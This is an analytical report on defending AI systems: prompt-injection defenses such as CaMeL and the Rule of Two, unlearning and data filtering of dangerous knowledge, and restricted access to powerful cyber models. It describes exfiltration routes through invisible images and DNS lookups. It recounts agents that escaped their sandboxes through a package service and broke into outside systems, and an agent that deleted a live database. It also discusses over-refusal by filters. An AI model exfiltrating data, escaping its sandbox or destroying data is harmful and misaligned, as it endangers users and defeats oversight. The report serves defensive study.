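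The strict version also records indirect influence. If a plan sends a reminder only when an email says that a bill is overdue, the email affects whether the reminder is sent, even though none of its words appear in the reminder. The strict version therefore labels the reminder as influenced by the email. The test alone, with no successes in 108 attempts, rules out only success rates above about 2.7% at 95% confidence, so the design is a better reason to believe that such attacks fail.

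Without any added defense, only 0.2% of 935 attacks using ordinary planted instructions succeeded against the same agent. Choi and colleagues attribute this resistance to the model's training. But these attacks came from a fixed list, and PIGuard's perfect score on a fixed list dropped when the attacks were rewritten over six rounds.

### The price in unfinished tasks

In Choi and colleagues' test, the strict version of CaMeL stopped all of the attacks but reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

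Ma and colleagues also found large losses when they ran CaMeL with five other models. The percentages for attacks refer to the rewritten ones, and some of the figures for undefended agents combine Ma and colleagues' results for separate groups of tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
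| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 26% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 53% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 39% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Attacks on CaMeL succeeded only in travel-planning tasks, not in the banking or office-chat tasks, where an attacker could do the most direct damage.

Whether CaMeL is worth using depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it prevented attacks that otherwise succeeded half the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered an attack success rate that was already under 2%, and the assistant completed 30 fewer tasks out of every 100. The rate without CaMeL is still too high for an assistant with access to a bank account, since an attacker who sends a thousand messages could expect about 18 to succeed. But few owners of an assistant that recommends restaurants would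 give up that many tasks to prevent those attacks.

These are small or older models, and a stronger model might write plans that complete more tasks under the same restrictions. GPT-5.4-mini completed twice as many tasks under CaMeL as GPT-4o-mini, which is some evidence for this.

Weaker protection can reduce an agent's usefulness much less. Choi and colleagues also tried attaching a random tag to the name of each data field, so that an attacker who can't guess the tag can't imitate, say, the sender field. The agent still completed 83.3% of the tasks, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.1% to 28.7%. The tag was close to a hard barrier against attacks that had to imitate a particular field, but it had no effect on attacks that added a false entry to a list, such as an invented payment among the transactions the agent was totaling.

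### The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent. Meta proposes a rule that a company can apply to the agents it already has. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Stealing the inbox requires all three. Email-Bot could drop the first by reading only messages from trusted senders, or the second by working in a test environment with no real data. It could drop the third by sending only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft.

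A fixed list of recipients is stronger than approval by a person, because the list removes the route to the stranger, while approval is a confirmation prompt with all the weaknesses of one. Under Meta's rule, either counts as giving up the third property, although Meta warns that a user may approve without reading. An attacker can also get past the list of trusted senders by taking over a trusted friend's account.

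An agent may change configuration partway through a session. It could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's internal systems. Any planted text it picked up on the web would still be in its memory, but the agent would have no way to send the company's data out.

Meta intends the rule for the period until researchers can make models detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. It says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or its use for spam. If a task needs all three properties, Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised.

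Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, mainly removes the third property. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or switches off live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can still search stored copies of web pages, because this sends no request outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the setting for companies and institutions in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

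The setting also restricts images in answers, because displaying an image from the web means requesting it from an address, and the address can contain data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted text caused the app to load invisible images. The request for each image carried part of the user's conversation to the attacker. Removing only the tools with "send" in their names would not have closed this route.

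Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Lockdown Mode is there to block the last step of data theft, and that a stored web page may still contain planted instructions. OpenAI does not claim that the setting prevents prompt injection. Administrators can also leave certain apps connected. Privacy Guides points out that such apps may have network access, so each exception could reopen a route for stolen data.

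### How a removed capability returns

Removing a tool takes away an ability only if the remaining tools can't provide it. An earlier version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running one that checks whether another machine is reachable. That command first looks up the other machine's name. An attacker could plant text that got the agent to put stolen data into the name, and the lookup would then deliver the data to the attacker.

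The number of combinations makes this kind of oversight likely. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody will review them all, and adding one more tool creates 20 more pairs. Checking the point where data leaves the network is easier than checking every combination of tools that could send it out.

That point can also be hard to find. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, which are meant to isolate programs from the rest of the network. The agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they all had access to a service that supplied software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used this service to send messages between sandboxes and requests to the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI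 research cluster. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, and no outside attacker was directing the agents.

The direct connection was missing, but the package service had its own connection and would make requests for anyone who could reach it. This is the same kind of failure as the theft through Claude Cowork, where the attacker could also use the one permitted destination.

General tools can restore many removed abilities at once. A command shell, the program through which a user types instructions to the operating system, can start almost any other program on the machine. If the email assistant has a shell and a network connection, removing its send function achieves almost nothing. General tools also limit CaMeL, which according to Christodorescu and colleagues assumes tools with a clear meaning. A policy can easily restrict an email's recipient, but it can do much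 less with a tool whose only input is a line of code that could do anything.

Removed permissions also return through ordinary use. Wang and colleagues write that users tired of prompts click "always allow", which widens what the agent may do, and that none of the products they examined has a sound way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that let it change live systems during development work. Permissions that expire at the end of each task would prevent this gradual widening, but users would have to answer more prompts.

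Finally, removing a capability makes an action impossible only as long as the software that enforces the limits works, and that software can have flaws. Examples include CaMeL's lost labels and Mythos Preview's attack on a virtual machine monitor, a type of program that companies use to confine agents. An agent can interact with its own sandbox, so whoever builds the sandbox has to assume that a capable model will test it for flaws.

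### Policies for work nobody can predict

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that the Hugging Face incident was a failure of system-level limits, and argues that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely. The package service made requests that no monitor checked, and it gave supposedly separate agents a shared place to write.

This reply is a little too convenient, because after any breach one can find some access that nobody checked. But the principles do lead to specific repairs, such as OpenAI making the package service read-only and blocking it from requesting anything except approved packages. If the only protection had been a model's training not to attack other companies, it would be much harder to say what to repair.

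The position paper also points out that removals accumulate. If a company forbids one more action and changes nothing else, every action it had forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model or a filter, however, may stop one attack and let through another that used to fail.

The strongest objection is that users may be unable to write an adequate policy. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new subtasks appear as it works. Many decisions also depend on context. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all temporary files in a project folder depends on how the owner uses that folder, and no general rule contains this information.

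Language models can draft the policies, but not yet reliably. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, the model produced about 71% of the rules that were needed. If a task needs five rules and the model misses each one independently, the chance that it produces all five is

0.71⁵ ≈ 18%.

The position paper concedes that turning a request in ordinary language into a correct policy is an unsolved problem. The two papers differ mainly in what they would have researchers study. Wang and colleagues also prefer fixed rules to a model's judgment, and want better ways for people to state them. They point out that none of the 21 products uses labels like CaMeL's, but this is weak evidence for their case, since companies may not have had time to adopt a recent idea.

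Ma and colleagues provide a more direct test of the objection. They compared three system-level defenses on the usual tasks and on a newer set of more open-ended ones, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Defense | Usual tasks completed | Open-ended tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 47% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63% | 7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 18% | 7.7% |
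| ROPE | 60% | 43% | 2.9% |

Progent and DRIFT use the user's request to determine which tools the agent should need, and block the rest. Progent barely reduced the agent's performance on the usual tasks, but it made the agent nearly useless on open-ended ones, as we would expect if the objection is right.

ROPE instead restricts where sensitive values may come from. An agent may use any tool, but the recipient of a payment, for example, must trace back to the user. With this model, ROPE kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness on the open-ended tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of those tasks completed fell from 37% to 25%. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its results need independent confirmation.

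If the result holds, the objection applies mainly to policies that try to predict an agent's steps. A company can't foresee every message its email assistant will have to read or every tool it will need, but it can decide in advance that contracts never go to addresses outside the company. That rule remains valid whatever task the user gives the assistant.

Some jobs need untrusted input, private data and a way to communicate at once. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders has to read strangers' messages, consult the order records and reply. The company can still remove most of the danger by limiting each session to the records of one customer, whose identity it has already checked, and by letting the assistant reply only to that customer. A customer who plants instructions in a message could then extract only their own order history.

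## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A company can remove an email assistant's send function because it is a separate piece of software. But a language model's knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly with every text. Ordinary training doesn't put what the model learns about viruses in any particular part of the weights.

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model in two ways. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which the model first learns. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops giving the answers the developer wants removed.

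Filtering requires the developer to choose what to leave out before the most expensive part of training begins. If the developer notices a danger afterwards, filtering can only address it by retraining the model from the start. Unlearning takes far less computing and works on an existing model, so it would be the obvious choice if it removed knowledge as well as filtering does.

### Suppressed or absent

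The simplest test of removal is to ask the model questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

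A low score still doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may have it and fail to use it. Researchers therefore fine-tune the model, or train it a little more on a small set of texts, and then test it again. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two common versions of this test, one with ten examples of the material the model was meant to forget and one with 1,000 unrelated examples. If training on unrelated text brings the answers back, the model must already have had them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) similarly scores the retrained model on forgotten material that the researchers left out of the retraining.

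The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune them. If fine-tuning easily restores the removed knowledge, removing it does little to limit access to it.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues work mostly at AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models were identical except for the filtering.

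The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last stage to a small classifier, which classified many as harmless and roughly halved the number removed from that stage. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which costs about $11,500 at $4 an hour for each processor. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

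The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the questions. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering caused no overall drop in scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

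O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the biological documents, in up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. According to their survey of earlier work, other safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the models that had undergone unlearning.

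Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the articles taught the models nothing about biological threats. It didn't change the filtered models' scores. One would expect this if circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge and filtering had kept it out.

They also tried to improve on filtering by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

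The experiment has limits. The models were weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original questions. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, but someone trying to cause harm needs more than that. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier.

### Knowledge that comes back

Later work on unlearning mostly confirms that it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a new method and tests it alongside two older ones on a model about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning on 1,600 examples (200 steps of eight) restored nearly all of the model's performance on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues used about a hundred times as many examples on their filtered models.

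Some newer methods slow the return of removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares models that had initially forgotten equally well, and finds that an attacker can recover less when its technique is added to existing methods. *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) follows the attack for longer. After ten passes through the retraining data, the recovery score was 0.999 for RMU, a widely used method, and 0.752 for the paper's own method. A lower score means that less knowledge came back. The paper acknowledges that the knowledge eventually returns under every method, and compares methods by how quickly this happens.

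An attacker may not need dangerous data to restore removed knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers made a model forget facts about certain people, then retrained it on harmless material. Retraining on sentences about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but retraining on texts about the same people in a different format did not.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two routes. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make each model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest models, with about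 a billion weights:

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| The same, followed by RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering single words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

The third method comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It hides only the unwanted words in a document, because they often appear in otherwise useful text.

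Suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel, and even two million is only a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. Both numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, without learning much medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks, the suppressed models caught up at predicting the papers, but long afterward they still did worse on medical questions than the models with whole documents filtered out.

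### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering the training data gives a developer one model with one set of gaps. A company that wants one version with virology knowledge for vaccine researchers and another without it for everyone else has to train two models, which is too expensive for the largest models.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Gradient Routing* that developers choose where in the network a model stores particular knowledge. Training on dangerous text then changes only a chosen set of weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a variant that also trains the model to do well on ordinary text with those weights switched off. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove the knowledge.

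The most extensive test so far is GRAM, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed at AE Studio with collaborators from Anthropic and describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added four small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. A virology text always trains the virology module. In the main experiment, it also trained the shared weights about half of the time because the model learned the subject better that way. The separation was therefore deliberately incomplete.

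Since the developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with five separately filtered models, and GRAM matched them with a fifth of the training. It also resisted retraining on half a million tokens about as well as filtering did, while the same retraining mostly reversed an unlearning method. They repeated the comparison with filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with and without a module widened as the models grew.

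GRAM removed more dangerous knowledge than filtering did when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabeled, so the filter missed many dangerous texts. They scored the remaining knowledge as a share of normal training. A model that scores 0.85 predicts texts on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM 0.60. Their explanation is that once a module has begun to specialize in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology texts. This advantage matters because no filter finds everything in a collection of billions of pages.

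But 0.60 is well above zero. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is grammar and general science, which the model keeps, so the score doesn't show what share of the dangerous knowledge survives. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether someone could use them to do harm.

### Genome models without viruses

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences the way language models learn from text. They are a good test of filtering because developers have released them openly and specified what they left out of the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes a DNA model that was the largest fully open biological model when it came out in February 2025. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so that the model couldn't help anyone design a human virus.

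Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people. The retrained model predicted 12 other such genomes somewhat better than the original did, but not significantly better than a version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria. On a task more relevant to misuse, the model retrained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model had done no better than chance. An existing program built for that one task scored 0.8, so a person who wanted this ability would have had little reason to retrain Evo 2.

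Leaving single species out of the training data seems to achieve very little. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers retrained Evo 2 on viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. This took 0.72 hours on one H100 and cost about $3. Princeton CITP's post on the study, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, adds that some harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's inner layers. If so, filtering doesn't always keep knowledge out of a model either.

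None of these studies could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, because there isn't one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. At 650 million weights, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect people (0.11% of the data) had over 60% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

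Retraining on the missing families restored almost everything, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose roughly fiftyfold between the models with 150 million and 3 billion weights. If that rate held, retraining a model a hundred times larger would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has tested this. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting.

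### The price of putting knowledge back

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model is a friction control because it makes misuse tedious rather than impossible. The attacker faces no caps or bans and needs only computation, data and skill to recover the knowledge.

The computation needed for retraining is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues likewise write that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

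They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents, which cover several subjects, cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble because it requires rarer expertise. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models, since most of the sequences are in public databases. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to get elsewhere, which depends on what other people decide to publish.

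GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries when the data are public and the weights are open, but that coding agents now reduce the time and skill needed to retrain a model. Only one group has to do the retraining, because it can publish the retrained model for everyone else to download.

An attacker may be able to skip retraining and supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models a summary of the relevant paper with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about the text they were given. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But every combination of defenses failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the paper.

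They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need someone to explain the paper, which a filtered model can still do well. Missing knowledge can also come from another model. Black and colleagues warn that the output of one biological tool easily becomes the input of the next, so testing each tool separately can miss what they do together.

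### Behind a company's service

The same removal is much stronger when the model runs on the developer's computers and users can only send it text. They can't fine-tune the weights, so the $50 attack isn't available to them. A jailbreak doesn't help much either. It can stop a model from refusing, but it can't extract a fact the model never learned, however many times the user rewords the question. The model might still guess the fact or work it out from what it did learn.

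Unlearning is also more useful in this setting than the retraining results suggest, because those results are for an attacker who has the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models only through the wording of questions, circuit breaking held up about as well as filtering overall, and each was better against a different attack.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which could bring suppressed knowledge back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* proposes that the company save the weight change that produced the unlearning and reapply it after each customer's fine-tuning. Reapplying the change lowered the model's scores on dangerous biology even after fine-tuning on the forgotten material. The method works only while the company controls the weights, because anyone who stole them could fine-tune the model without reapplying the change.

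Users can still paste in documents, but the company can check these with its filters, and it decides whether the model may search the web. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, discusses the related worry that future models will rediscover what developers removed. To learn virology from documents, a model might have to read millions of tokens, which a company could notice far more easily than a single forbidden question.

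### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

Nearly all the successes so far involve biology. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works there because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A model can't deduce from general principles which mutation a particular experiment found. Filtering has done much less to stop models from producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, because these behaviors don't depend on special facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

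The ability to attack software is more like skill at a trade than knowledge of a fact about a virus. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview's skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by leaving a particular set of hacking lessons out of the model's training.

One of the flaws the model found, for example, was in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame with a counter that can grow very large, but it records those numbers in a table that holds values only up to 65,535, and it also uses 65,535 to mean "empty". If a frame has enough sections, the program confuses a real section with an empty entry. Carlini and colleagues report that automated tests and human reviewers had missed this flaw since 2010.

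Finding the mistake required understanding how computers store numbers, following a value through a long program, and considering what happens when a frame has an absurd number of sections. A model that couldn't do these things would be bad at programming and at repairing such flaws.

A developer could still filter out working exploits and papers on attack techniques, which might slow a model down, particularly a weaker one. The closest thing to a test of this is GRAM's cybersecurity module, which Roland and colleagues trained on cybersecurity papers. They measured how well the model predicted such papers without the module, but not whether the model became worse at finding flaws in code. They acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

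Removing dangerous knowledge is easier in biology than in programming, but only by degree. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge in their models, the models also became somewhat worse at biology in general, and Black and colleagues note that a model that knows nothing about viruses can't help design vaccines. But a chatbot without advanced virology is still useful to almost everyone, whereas a coding assistant that can't reason about what might go wrong in a program is of little use to a programmer.

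### What developers say they filter

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in January 2026 that most leading companies use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

A developer that reports filtering its training data has not necessarily removed dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes data filtering for a new language model under the heading of safety. The developer removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says it will filter for individual harms in future training.

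Anthropic has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The company is cautious partly because GRAM hasn't been tested on very large models and because some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

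The developers of biological models have been the most specific about what they removed. Evo 2's developers named the group of viruses they excluded. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. Because they published the weights and the exclusions, outsiders could measure how well the filtering worked and how hard it was to undo. Outsiders can't do the same for a hosted model, where a user who gets no answer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

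## Restricted access and the cost to legitimate users

A developer that can't remove a capability without damaging the model can instead use restricted access, which limits the capability to vetted users. For everyone else, this can work like removal.

### From Project Glasswing to Claude Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work, and the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

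Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June, all of which had to meet its security requirements. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes as its most powerful model yet for wider use.

Fable and Mythos are now two versions of one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains how the November versions differ. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, but filters block exploit writing, most biology research, and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organizations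 must apply to use it.

Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access through its Cyber Verification Program. It most recently extended access on 30 November, when it announced Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that the company was already vetting researchers and organizations for access to its stronger cyber models. OpenAI later gave a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions, while the public version has guardrails against cyberattacks.

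### What an outsider faces

In April, outsiders had no way to send requests to Mythos Preview, so clever wording and patience could not help them. This was a hard barrier as long as nobody stole the model or a partner's login.

Members of the public who use Fable reach the powerful model, but a filter controls whether it answers. The filter is a friction control, because a jailbreak that gets past it gives access to the same abilities that Mythos users have. Blocked requests go to an older model, which is better protection in one respect, since no wording can extract a skill it lacks. But the older model only helps if the filter blocks the request.

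Vetted users still face some filters. According to Cycode, a security company in the program, Anthropic blocks all users from activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks activities that serve both attack and defense, such as exploiting a flaw to show that it is real, but allows these after vetting.

Vetting is another control that people can get past. Anthropic reviews the applications itself, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026), but an attacker might invent a convincing security company, bribe someone at a real one, or steal an account. The model may not detect this, because a penetration test and a break-in can consist of the same steps. They differ in whether the system's owner gave permission, and a user can lie about that.

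The risk also grows with the number of member organizations. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. To limit the damage, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* required members to let the company retain their data. The company can then catch a stolen account through account review, though possibly too late.

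Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the verification program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. These customers can't prompt the model freely, so much of its capability is unavailable to them. Some could presumably still scan someone else's open-source code and misuse the results.

### How restriction becomes delay

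Restricting one model works only while attackers have nothing comparable. According to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that other companies could release models of this class without safeguards against misuse within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Kimi K3, a model with public weights, has already completed AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, though less often than Mythos Preview. Each model made only ten attempts, so this is weak evidence that the two are close in skill, but it makes it hard to believe that Mythos Preview is several years ahead.

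Vetting the users of Mythos keeps the capability from attackers only until anyone can download a comparable model. The restriction is therefore a delay, like a bank's 24-hour hold on payments, except that Anthropic's competitors, rather than Anthropic itself, decide when it ends.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the purpose of restricting access was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws. By the June expansion, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

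The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 10,000 flaws fall to 1,250 in six months and about 156 in a year. If halving takes six months, 5,000 remain after six months and 2,500 after a year. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations expect companies to be overwhelmed in the near term, because attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Still, a repaired flaw stays repaired after the restriction stops working, so even a short delay can have lasting value.

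### Who goes without

Anthropic gave priority to organizations whose failure could harm the most people. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This priority seems reasonable when access is scarce, but it leaves out small companies, volunteers and most academics, whose software has the same kinds of flaws and who have less money to find them.

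Governments also had to wait for a private company's decision. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* notes that Canada's access depends on the will of an American company. It also reports criticism that limiting access is a marketing ploy to make the technology seem indispensable. AISI's tests make it hard to argue that the danger was invented, though Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity.

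One of Anthropic's own benchmarks gives an idea of what people without Mythos lose. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off, or about 152 fewer. A defender using Opus 5.5 this way could still find most of these flaws, but ordinary customers only get it with the safeguards on, and penetration testers may find that a public model refuses the main part of their job.

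Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. This is an average, and the share could be much higher for security researchers. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it is equally robust. If that is correct and users made similar requests of both models, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks stopped harmless work.

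Reviewers who vet applicants turn away some legitimate users and admit some attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the reviewers reject 95% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else. They keep out 95 attackers and 990 legitimate users, and admit five attackers. Whether the vetting is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attacker could do and on what the rejected legitimate users can use instead.

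Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden on legitimate users. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from August, announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. According to CyberScoop, an earlier version of Claude Security, which ran on the public model Opus 4.8, had helped customers repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If Anthropic had removed the capability from every model, it would have avoided the vetting, but its partners would have lost the tool that found their 10,000 flaws.

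### Favoring defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles differential access, a 2025 proposal for giving defenders an advantage over attackers. Under this proposal, a developer promotes its less dangerous cyber capabilities widely, manages access to riskier ones, and limits the most dangerous to a few defenders, chosen by how important they are and how safely they can handle the tool. Project Glasswing began close to the strictest level and moved toward managed access as Anthropic admitted more users.

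One objection is that attackers will get comparable tools anyway, by downloading an open model, stealing a closed one or building their own. This is also part of the proposal's case for giving defenders early access, since denying the tool to everyone would leave defenders unprepared when attackers get it.

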